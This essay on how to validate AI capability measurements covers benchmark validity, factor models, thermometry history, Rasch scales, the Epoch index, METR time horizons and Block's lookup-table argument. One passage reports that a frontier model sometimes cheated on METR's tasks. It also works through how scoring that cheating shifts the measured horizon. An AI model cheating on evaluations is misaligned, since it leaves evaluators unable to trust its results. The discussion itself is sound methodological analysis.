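Cronbach and Meehl describe how a test can become more trustworthy than the standard that people first used to check it. People first found that a column of mercury rises when a thing feels hotter. They then found that observers agree better about the mercury than about the feeling, and that samples of the same material melt at nearly the same reading. Eventually a theory of moving molecules explained why the mercury rises. By then people could use the thermometer to correct judgements made by touch. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale has a similar history.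 Psychologists first valued it because it agreed with teachers' judgements, and they dropped other measures, such as reaction time. Later, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers called him stupid, psychologists looked for something that was distorting the teachers' judgement. The thermometer has better support, because the evidence from melting points and the behaviour of gases doesn't rely on anybody's sense of warmth.

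When a prediction fails, the psychologist can legitimately blame the test, the theory or the experiment. She may also repair the theory, for instance by dividing anxiety into two types, but Cronbach and Meehl insist that she then collect new data, since she shaped the repaired theory to fit the old data. This rule also matters for Freiesleben's advice that when scores conflict with the network, researchers should usually doubt the benchmark first, because benchmark design is immature. If they always did this, no score could count against CHC as a theory of language models.

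Fresh data do not help if all the tests share one flaw. Cronbach and Meehl mention a test of data interpretation on which scores depended strongly on a habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true". Other tests with the same answer options might have agreed with it for that reason. For language models, the shared flaw could be a multiple-choice format, or a second model that marks every test and gives long answers higher marks. Scores with such a flaw might still be highly repeatable. Replication Index's *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) says that researchers often confuse this kind of reliability with validity, which requires more than repeatable scores.

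The best protection is to use tests that have little in common apart from the construct. Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour, because a rival explanation that fits them all is harder to find. They also suggest intervening, for example by coaching pupils for a test. If their schoolwork improves along with their scores, the test is measuring something that matters at school, but if only the scores rise, it isn't. Evaluators can do the same with a model by giving it extra training on sums and checking whether it also gets better at totalling bills.

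Correlations between tests also don't depend on how high the scores are, even when the tests are good. If leaked answers added 20 points to every model's score on one test, its correlations with other tests wouldn't change. A network of correlations can therefore support the claim that one model adds better than another, but to claim that a model *can* add, an evaluator must also decide what score is enough and check that the model's score isn't inflated.

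### What benchmark designers report

Few psychologists have done what Cronbach and Meehl proposed. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack says that many psychologists use the term "construct validity" but few quantify it with nomological networks, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the corresponding habits in AI. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 2,189 contained "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model". Screening with a language model reduced them to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then chose the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers answered a set list of questions about each paper, including what it set out to measure,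 how it scored the answers and what it concluded.

| What the 445 papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others of similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Among the papers that gave a definition, 47.8 percent defined something contested, such as "harmlessness", with many possible definitions or no clear one. The figure of 53.4 percent for evidence of validity is generous, because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The figure that matters most for a nomological network is the 35.2 percent of papers that compared their benchmark with a similar one. The rest gave no evidence of whether their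 scores converged with anything.

The reviewers also found that fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and that 12.3 percent took all their items from data that was easy to get. Bean and colleagues explain the danger with questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's success on these questions wouldn't predict how it does with larger numbers.

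Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers. Their agreement was moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The decimals in the table are therefore not very reliable, but the large gaps are too wide to be explained by reviewer disagreement. The review covers only what researchers wrote in papers up to 2024. A benchmark can be a good measure even if its designers never showed that it was, and the companies that now run many of the most important tests don't always publish them at conferences.

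### A network for 4,395 models

Kearns, who also worked on the review, tried to extract capabilities from actual test scores. The scores came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, which stopped accepting models in March 2025. They cover 4,395 open models, from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 multiple-choice subtasks of the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The subtasks include counting objects, detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them.

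Almost all the scores rose and fell together. The average correlation between two subtasks, based on how they ranked the models, was 0.64. The highest was 0.93, between two subtasks about recalling details from lists, and the lowest was 0.11. When Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict, the average fell to 0.48, so size explained some of the agreement between subtasks, but much of the agreement remained.

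Psychologists usually analyse such data with a latent factor model:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of a model's scores, f is a shorter list of its capabilities, L contains the strength of the connection between each capability and each score, and e is whatever is peculiar to a single test, such as a confusing format. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" adds a second equation, in which n is the number of parameters:

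f = w log n + u

Each capability now depends partly on size, to a degree given by w, and partly on other factors, u. Kearns also adjusted the scores to account for lucky guesses and for the S-shaped curve that scores tend to follow as models grow. With five capabilities and adjusted scores, the fit was as follows.

| Measure of fit | Better if | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | higher | 0.984 | 0.978 |
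| RMSEA | lower | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| AIC | lower | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| BIC | lower | 222,703 | 219,439 |

CFI and RMSEA measure how closely a statistical model reproduces the data. By convention, a CFI of at least 0.95 is excellent, and an RMSEA of up to 0.10 is acceptable. Both versions meet these standards, though the version with size fits slightly worse. AIC and BIC weigh the likelihood of the data against the number of quantities estimated, and the version with size is clearly better on both.

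In an ordinary factor model of the unconverted scores, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variation that the subtasks share, and it correlated with size. In the structured model, which includes size and also uses the converted scores, the three largest factors account for 41, 36 and 14 percent. Kearns infers that including size shows the dominant factor to be an illusion, and that the general factor Ilić and Gignac found is best explained as a stand-in for size. But the dominant factor seems to break up because the scores were converted, not because size was included. Kearns also fitted a model to the converted scores without size, and its three largest factors account for nearly the same shares, 41, 37 and 14 percent.

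The predictions are a better test of whether the network could have failed. Kearns left out each of the 19 subtasks in turn and estimated the capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the 80 percent of models that scored lowest on the missing subtask to estimate how it depends on those capabilities, and predicted the scores of the top 20 percent. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method that does not account for errors specific to one test and 3.56 for prediction from model size alone.

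Kearns's method beat the earlier one on 12 of the 19 subtasks. A fair coin tossed 19 times would come up heads at least 12 times about 18 percent of the time, and Kearns reports that the difference in average error is not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70 percent of that difference comes from a single subtask, which tests the order in which events happen. So these results give little reason to prefer the new method for prediction.

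Its advantage over size is much firmer, since its errors were lower on all 19 subtasks, as were the earlier method's. A model's scores on 18 subtasks therefore carry information about the nineteenth that its parameter count doesn't, and the result could easily have been different. That information may not be about separate capabilities, however. Models of the same size differ in how much text they were trained on, and more training could raise all the scores together. The subtasks also come from one benchmark and are all multiple-choice, so a general skill at choosing options would help on the nineteenth too.

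Kearns interprets the three main factors by the subtasks they affect most, linking one to simple counting and reading tables, another to sarcasm and common sense, and a third, found mostly in the largest models, to keeping track of changes over several steps. These descriptions are plausible, but Kearns arrived at them after seeing the results, and grants that the data can't show that the capabilities cause the scores. Under Cronbach and Meehl's rule, the descriptions need to be tested on new data. An evaluator could pick tasks with typed answers from outside BIG-Bench Hard, say in advance which of them require keeping track of changes, and see whether the third factor predicts success on those tasks better than on the others.

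## Ability and difficulty scales

A correlation between two tests can support the claim that one model adds better than another, but evaluators often want to say how much better, or how fast models are improving, and for that they need a scale. Physicists had to build a temperature scale before they had a theory of heat they could trust, and they faced the same circularity in measurement that Bridgman later faced with his pressure gauges.

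### The circle in thermometry

Hasok Chang told this history in a book published in 2004. A set of lecture slides on the book, NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, gives his statement of the circle in four steps:

1. We want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. We can't observe X directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury.
3. The inference requires a law that gives X as a function of Y.
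4. To discover or test that law, we would need to know the values of both X and Y.

The choice of law affects the resulting scale. Suppose thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water all read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, with even divisions between. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. Someone who trusts any one of these liquids will conclude that the other two expand unevenly.

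In 1772 the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tried to find the best thermometer fluid by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees, for example, should give 50. In a mixture that should have been at 40 degrees, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol thermometer 33.7 and the water thermometer 19.2, so he preferred mercury. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. John Dalton rejected that assumption in 1808, and testing it directly would have required a thermometer already known to be right.

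Bridgman found the same circularity in very short times as in the diameter of the electron. Chang (2019), in *Notes to Operationalism*, quotes him asking what it means to say that an electron hitting an atom comes to rest in 10⁻¹⁸ seconds. Like the diameter, this figure gets its meaning only from the equations of electrodynamics, which physicists could not test without measuring such quantities. Bridgman called this a vicious circle. People who studied heat were better off because they could compare several instruments.

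### Regnault's check

The French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault began asking whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other, instead of which thermometer was true. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least give the same reading in the same situation. This check needs no theory of heat, but it assumes that a thing has only one temperature at a time, which Chang thinks neither logic nor experience can prove.

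In 1847 Regnault published readings from mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass. Two of them compare with an air thermometer as follows (all in °C).

| Air | Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

At the top of the range, the two mercury thermometers differed by 6.5 degrees just because of the glass. Air thermometers agreed much more closely. Regnault filled two with air at different densities, and up to about 340 degrees they never differed by more than 0.29 degrees. He concluded that only the air thermometer could be trusted above 100 degrees. A thermometer filled with a different gas, however, disagreed with the air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at about 320.

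Regnault's apparatus itself contained mercury thermometers, which measured the temperature of the air in some thin tubes. Chang defends their use because the tubes held so little air that an error there would hardly have affected the result, and because Regnault judged the instruments only by whether their final readings agreed.

Agreement of this kind is necessary for a good thermometer but not sufficient, because two kinds of thermometer might each be perfectly consistent and still disagree with each other. Granados Mateo adds in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that Regnault could always have varied some further condition, so he had to judge when the agreement was good enough.

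### Stepwise correction

Chang answers the circularity problem with what he calls epistemic iteration. Scientists start from an existing standard without treating it as certain, use it to build a better one, and then use the new standard to correct the old. NYU's slides for the later chapters, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, illustrate this with an experiment on mixing fluids. The vessel affects the final temperature unless it starts at the temperature of the mixture, which is what the experimenter is trying to find. Chang suggests starting the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two fluids, measuring the mixture, setting the vessel to the measured temperature, and repeating.

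Suppose the mixture alone would settle at 60 degrees and the vessel supplies a fifth of the total heat capacity. If the vessel starts at 50, the result is 58. Starting it at 58 gives 59.6, and starting it at 59.6 gives 59.92. Each round removes four fifths of the remaining error, and the experimenter doesn't need to know that the answer is 60.

Several imperfect instruments can also support each other. Granados Mateo describes how Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, a thermocouple and alcohol thermometers. All gave results around −40 °C, and none served as a foundation for the others.

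According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Bas van Fraassen likewise holds that the circle seems vicious only to people who demand a starting point without presuppositions. But mutual adjustment can also preserve a mistake. The encyclopedia gives Thomas Kuhn's example of Dalton's law that elements combine in whole-number proportions by weight. The law at first conflicted with some of the best measurements, and chemists improved their methods by assuming it was true. Their assumption was correct, but the same approach could have led them to keep a false law.

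An independent instrument reduces the danger of circularity. Using a mercury thermometer to test whether things expand when heated seems circular, because the thermometer relies on the expansion of mercury. Experimenters can avoid this by first checking the mercury thermometer against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which doesn't rely on expansion.

### The Rasch model

Able systems solve hard items, and hard items are those that only able systems solve. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* openly describes its index in this way. It counts models as more capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks as more difficult if capable models do badly on them. (Cupples (2018), in *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, finds a similar circle in measures of patients' quality of life.)

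Psychologists deal with it by estimating ability and difficulty together, a method called item response theory. One of its simplest forms is the Rasch model, published in 1960. If θ is a system's ability and b is an item's difficulty, the probability that the system solves the item is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, P is one half. For θ = 1 and b = 0, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so P = 1/1.37, or 0.73. If we add 5 to both, so that θ = 6 and b = 5, the difference is still 1 and P is still 0.73. Adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so evaluators have to choose the zero by convention.

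Even so, the model makes testable predictions. Suppose evaluators run two language models many times on two items and have measured all but one of the four success rates below.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 50% |
| Model B | 50% | ? |

If the difficulty of item 1 is set to 0, model A's ability must be 1, because it solves the item in about 73 percent of its attempts, and model B's must be 0, because it solves the item half the time. A solves item 2 half the time, so that item's difficulty must be 1, and B should solve it in about 27 percent of its attempts. If B instead solves it 60 percent of the time, no choice of abilities and difficulties will fit the Rasch model, because B is worse than A on item 1 but better on item 2.

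In general, testing n systems on m items gives nm success rates, and the evaluator has n + m − 1 numbers to adjust after choosing the zero of the scale. That leaves (n − 1)(m − 1) rates that could contradict the model. Defining "able" and "hard" in terms of each other is harmless to the extent that the results can contradict the model in this way.

An evaluator can apply Regnault's check to a test by splitting it in two and seeing whether each half gives the systems the same abilities, apart from chance. A test can also fail because something that should not matter affects the result, as the glass did in Regnault's thermometers. *TaskEval* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models on a set of programming tasks, with 18 different prompts for each task. All five models solved one database task with its original prompt, which included an example that nearly gave away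 the answer. Over the 18 prompts, however, the task was hard, with a difficulty of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. All five failed a task about sorted lists with its original prompt, yet its difficulty over the 18 prompts was only 0.17. A difficulty estimated from one prompt may therefore reflect the wording rather than the task.

A good fit leaves two questions open. Like a network of correlations, it doesn't single out which ability θ measures. It also doesn't establish what equal differences in θ mean. If we write A for exp(θ) and D for exp(b), the Rasch model becomes:

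P / (1 − P) = A / D

This version makes exactly the same predictions, so test scores are no basis for choosing between the two scales. But if three successive models have θ of 1, 2 and 3, their values of A are about 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so progress looks steady when measured by θ and accelerating when measured by A.

This bears on an old dispute in psychology. Joel Michell complained that psychologists assume, without testing it, that attributes like intelligence are quantities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied that item response theory tests this assumption. They are right that results such as B's 60 percent would count against a single quantity, but even perfect results would not determine the size of its units.

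### Difficulty from the models compared

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They treat a whole benchmark like a single item and the score on it like a probability:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how steeply scores rise with capability. The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual scores.

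Multiplying every α by a number and dividing every C and D by it also changes nothing, so the unit is as arbitrary as the zero. Ho and colleagues therefore set D to 0 and α to 1 for one benchmark, WinoGrande. This leaves 253 numbers to fit 1,324 scores, so the formula could easily have fit them badly. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted values account for 81 percent of the variation on average. This is weaker evidence for the formula than predicting new scores would be, because the same scores helped determine the fitted values.

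Models with no benchmark in common can still be compared, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. If one group of models were tested only on old benchmarks and another only on new ones, we could add 5 to every ability and difficulty estimate in the first group and fit the data equally well. Ho and colleagues excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, partly to increase overlap.

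To fix the scale of the public index, Epoch AI uses two language models instead of WinoGrande, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. It warns that absolute values are meaningless by themselves. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* lists Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162.48, with a range from 159.33 to 165.76. GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 161.71 is well within that range, so the ranking of the two is uncertain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score has no range because it is set by convention, like 0 degrees for melting ice.

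Epoch also says the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the modelling assumptions determine these intervals, as they do for IQ. The objection is sound, because the version with A and D would fit the same scores but give different intervals.

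The index's main weakness is that it depends on which models and benchmarks go into it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't capture everything a model can do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified than its capability estimate implied. Several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, while Google's Gemini models did better than expected. If Epoch added ten more coding benchmarks, Claude models would probably rise relative to Gemini models without any change to the models themselves.

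The method also gives little information about benchmarks that are much too hard for the models tested. With α = 1, a model 5 units below a benchmark's difficulty should score 0.7 percent, and a model 7 units below should score 0.09 percent. On a benchmark of 50 problems, both will probably solve none. Ho and colleagues think this makes their method overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. The estimates will change as better models take these benchmarks, and Epoch says it may also revisit the two fixed points.

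### Difficulty from human working time

METR gets the difficulty of a task from people instead of models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. People with the relevant skills do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. Language models then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve to each model's success rate as the tasks get longer, and the length at which the curve passes 50 percent is the model's time horizon. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's horizon, the curve is:

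P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

A larger β means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of two hours and β = 0.6, the formula gives a 60 percent chance of success on a one-hour task and 30 percent on an eight-hour task. The chance reaches 80 percent only when tasks are as short as 12 minutes, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can be relied on for two hours of work.

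Mathematically, this is the Rasch model with an added slope, where the logarithm of h is the ability and the logarithm of t is the difficulty. But the difficulties no longer depend on which models took the test. Results could also refute the method's claim that models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. The method also has a unit people understand.

The definition now depends on people's ability, since somebody has to decide who counts as skilled. If evaluators time only the people who finish, a task that nine out of ten experts fail may look no harder than one that all ten finish, as long as the recorded times are the same. Human time is also an imperfect guide to what is hard for models. Developers in the study by Tambon and colleagues rated the sorting task harder than the database task, 4 against 3 on a six-point scale, but the sorting task was much easier for the models.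 *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human*, a post on LessWrong, reports that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so a single scale of difficulty doesn't work for both. The post tries using four abilities instead of one.

Long tasks raise a more practical problem, because paying experts for days of work is expensive. METR has few measured human times for its longest tasks and has to estimate many of the rest. The formula uses only the ratio of t to h, so if the estimates for all the tasks were twice the true times, the horizon would double and the curve would fit just as well, which means models' scores can't reveal the error. If only the long tasks had inflated times, the curve might bend, but evaluators could mistake that for a real change in how models handle long tasks.

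METR's June 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol had a different problem, because the model sometimes cheated. Its horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours under another scoring method. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) had already warned that METR's tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

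To see why the choice matters, suppose a model attempts many 16-hour tasks, solves 40 percent honestly, cheats on 30 percent and fails the rest. If we use only these tasks and keep β at 0.6, the horizon is as follows:

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 40% | 8 hours |
| Left out | 57% | 26 hours |
| Counts as success | 70% | 66 hours |

Success changes slowly with task length, so a moderate change in the success rate moves the horizon a long way. How to score cheating also depends partly on what "can do the task" means. Excluding attempts in which the model cheats resembles Harding and Sharadin's rule of judging a model only when it tries to do the task, but it may overstate the model's ability if the model cheats mostly on tasks it would otherwise fail. Counting cheating as failure instead measures how often someone who gives the model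 a task will get honest work back. More data would not settle which rule to use, so evaluators should state their rule before they see the scores.

### Difficulty from rated demands

When METR estimates how long a task would take, it relies on somebody's judgement of the task. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) base their method, ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), on such judgements. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing increasing levels of one demand, such as a kind of reasoning or knowledge of some field. A language model uses the rubrics to rate each test item. For example, a question about the boiling point of a rare compound might get a high rating for chemistry and a low one for reasoning.

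The evaluator then gives the items to the system and plots its success rate against the level of each demand. The system's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. This gives a profile of abilities instead of one number, and the evaluator can compare that profile with the demands of a new item to predict whether the system will succeed.

Zhou and colleagues tried this on 15 language models and 63 tasks. The ratings predicted success on individual items better than methods that used the items' text without rubrics, especially on tasks and benchmarks not used to fit the predictions. The ratings also showed that benchmarks often demand abilities other than those they are supposed to measure. A reasoning test may be hard mainly because it requires obscure knowledge, which a difficulty estimated from scores alone would not reveal.

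Like METR's times, the ratings don't depend on how the tested models perform, so results can contradict them. If models solved more items at level 4 of a reasoning scale than at level 2, and the items were otherwise alike, the scale would be flawed. An evaluator could also rate an item that no existing model can solve, while Ho and colleagues' method handles such items badly.

The rubrics are the weak point, because somebody had to decide what makes level 4 more demanding than level 3, and nothing ensures that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 1 to 2. The language model that rates the items may also miss what makes an item hard, particularly if it couldn't solve the item itself. Human experts can check a sample of its ratings, but they may make the same mistakes. Items that are demanding in one way also tend to be demanding in others. If most items that require a high level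 of reasoning also require a lot of knowledge, the evaluator can't tell from a system's failures which ability it lacks without items that are high on one scale and low on the other.

In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) asks evaluators to specify what type of scale they use and which transformations leave its meaning unchanged. The safest reading of ADeLe's levels is that higher ones are harder. Claiming that one model's reasoning is twice another's would need further argument.

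### Agreement between scales

Pouillet trusted his result because different instruments agreed, and the Epoch index and METR's time horizon also agree to some extent. Ho and colleagues took the models that had both a capability estimate and a time horizon, fitted a line to about 60 percent of them, and tested it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Individual benchmarks usually accounted for less, with a median of 62 percent among the 18 that had enough data. FrontierMath reached 97 percent, but with only about ten models, a close fit is much more likely to arise by chance.

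The fitted line was h = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), where C is capability and h is the horizon in minutes. It gives GPT-4 (C = 1.60) a horizon of about four minutes and GPT-5 (C = 2.65) a horizon of about three hours. Epoch later reported that 5 points on its public index corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon when the index launched. At that rate, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is more than four doublings, corresponds to over 20 points, more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

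The agreement is evidence that the scales have something in common, but weaker evidence than the 85 percent figure suggests. Newer models are generally better at almost everything, so any two measures that rise over time will correlate strongly. The forum post on the index adds that benchmarks depend partly on the models that exist when they are written. People write new tests when the old ones become too easy, which could make both scales speed up together even if the underlying ability did not. Comparing models released at about the same time would be a harder test. If the index ranked those models in the same order as their horizons, the passage of time could not explain the agreement.

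## Reference to internal structure

Evaluators can rate a model's ability without knowing how it produces its answers. A critic may object that a model that recites sums could get the same score as one that works them out, and that only the second can add. Kalaitzidis had a similar worry when he asked for tests that would tell one mechanism of learning from another. If the critic is right, a definition of "can add" has to mention the model's internal workings as well as its output.

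### Words that wait for a mechanism

In W. V. Quine's view, words like "soluble" refer to internal structure even when the people who use them know nothing about it. In *Natural Kinds*, he considers a lump of sugar that has never been in water. People call it soluble because they think it is the same kind of thing as others that did dissolve. But Quine (1969) thought "kind" was unclear. Any two things are both members of any number of sets, so counting the sets they share doesn't measure how alike they are. Counting shared properties would work if things had to be significantly similar to share a property, but then "property" is no clearer than "kind".

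Quine expected science to make the vague notion of similarity unnecessary, one word at a time. Once chemists can describe the structure that lets things dissolve, they no longer need to say that soluble things are alike. Until then, "soluble" stands in for a description they expect to give later.

On this view, "This untested model can add" means that the model has the structure, whatever it turns out to be, that makes other models get sums right. The claim has a meaning before the model is tested, which it would not have under Carnap's partial definitions. But it assumes that the other models share such a structure. Lewis's revised conditional analysis assumes less, because it requires each thing to have some intrinsic property that causes its response, but not the same property in every case.

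On Quine's account, a model could also pass every test by some other means and still lack the ability. Whether that is possible depends on whether behaviour alone can ever be enough to count as having the ability.

### A machine that looks up every reply

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) makes the best-known argument that behaviour is not enough for intelligence. It argues against the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can pass the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. By "intelligent" Block means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else. Before arguing against the idea, he strengthens it as much as he can.

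The crudest version equates intelligence with passing the test. In a version in Carnap's style, a system that takes the test is intelligent if and only if it passes. Both treat the test as infallible, so Block instead defines intelligence as a disposition to pass, but this still depends on the judge, who may be too sharp or too easily fooled. For example, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to his imitation psychiatrist, a program of about 200 lines that picked out key words and returned stock phrases. Asking the judge whether the machine is as intelligent as an average person would make the definition circular.

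Block drops the judge and requires "sensible" replies instead. He doubts that anyone can define "sensible" without begging the question, but assumes for the sake of argument that it can be done. He also replaces the disposition with a capacity, because a person who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid is still intelligent. A disposition is roughly a list of statements of the form "given this input, the system gives this output". The statements for a capacity also mention internal states, such as wanting to answer or, for a machine, having intact fuses. Block finally defines intelligence, at least in conversation, as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

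Block then describes a machine that meets it. Programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. Its replies are always sensible, yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of everything it prints. He compares it to a man called Jones who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once, but only by copying each one's moves against the other, so the brilliance is theirs.

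Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, but not that the system must produce it the way humans do. If Martians traded with us, wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds processed information differently from ours. His argument rules out at least one mechanism but doesn't settle whether others can produce intelligent behaviour.

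This fits ordinary talk about ability, but whether a lookup table qualifies seems to depend on whether the word is "able" or "intelligent". A program that stores all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers is a small version of Block's machine, yet it seems able to add those numbers. People who say that a program can add want to know which sums it will get right. Calling a machine intelligent usually also means giving it credit for its answers, so it matters where they came from.

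### How large the table would be

Critics could reply that nobody can build the machine. Block estimated that an hour's test might need 100 sentences, with 10¹⁵ meaningful choices for each, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He thought the size was irrelevant, because a definition of intelligence is a claim about a concept, and a single logically possible exception refutes it.

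*There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) calculates the longest test a memorizing machine could pass under the laws of physics. It assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries 5 bits, or about 17 bits a second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. A table that filled the universe, with one bit in every cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, would cover 37 seconds of conversation. Making the universe ten times as wide would add only 0.6 seconds.

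Such a table would be useless anyway, because a reply from its far side would take billions of years to arrive. When Shieber required the machine to fetch its replies in time, the longest test it could pass fell to 27 seconds, enough for about 90 words. For a store one mile in radius with a terabit in each cubic centimetre, the limit was 5.6 seconds. In a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he comments that a test of a few seconds is not a Turing Test.

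Shieber argues elsewhere that the test itself can show whether a system meets the extra conditions that Block and others want to add to behaviour. Addition is a simple example. There are 8.1 × 10⁷⁹ ordered pairs of 40-digit numbers, roughly as many as atoms in the observable universe. If a program gets 200 random sums of that length right, we can conclude without inspecting its internal structure that it isn't looking them up.

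This is a good answer for evaluators, because their claims concern machines that somebody could build. But it doesn't defend the behavioural definition as an account of the concept, which was all that Block attacked, and it covers only machines that store every reply. Block suggested that a machine combining some stored conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread questions. Shieber's calculation does not apply to that machine. One could amend the definition to require that the system avoid an explosion of storage or search, but, as Block points out, that requirement refers to internal processing, so anyone who adds it has accepted his point.

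McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, denies that even the finished table is obviously stupid. Suppose cognitive scientists had a program that modelled a human mind. An automatic procedure could run it through every possible hour-long conversation, store the replies and discard the program. Programmers do this on a small scale when they replace a slow calculation with a table of its results. The table would have to record pauses too, since a person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. McDermott argues that the table would be an optimised version of the program, so anyone who credits the program with mental states should credit the table with them too.

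A defender of Block could answer that the thinking took place while the original program ran, and that the table only plays it back, just as a record player reproduces a pianist's performance without being able to play the piano. But unlike a record player, the table can respond to requests. Intuitions about an object that could never exist are probably a poor guide here, and neither side has much else to support its view.

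### A few right answers

Shieber's calculation applies only to tests in which any question could be asked. An exam of a few dozen questions is much easier to pass without the ability it is meant to measure, yet people trust such exams. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this trust is reasonable when people take the exam but may not be when models do.

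They start from a concept, such as the haiku, and the set of all strings relevant to it, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation f of the concept assigns 1 to each string it counts as valid and 0 to each of the others. Write f\* for the correct interpretation, F_h for the set of interpretations that people may have, and F_l for the set that language models may have. A keystone S is a smallest set of strings for which the following holds:

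If f belongs to F_h, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A person who gets the keystone right has understood the whole concept. Keystones can be small because people misunderstand things in few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one example exposes the mistake.

Suppose that people who haven't mastered addition make only two kinds of mistake. Some never carry, and some write out each column in full.

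| | 23 + 34 | 27 + 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds correctly | 57 | 62 |
| Never carries | 57 | 52 |
| Writes out each column in full | 57 | 512 |
| Has memorised these two sums and guesses the rest | 57 | 62 |

For these people, the sum 27 + 35 is a keystone on its own, while a correct answer to 23 + 34 shows nothing. If a model can also be in the state described in the last row, 27 + 35 is no longer a keystone for it. Mancoridis and colleagues say that a model in that state has "potemkin understanding", after the sham Potemkin villages, because it answers 27 + 35 correctly but its interpretation is not f\*.

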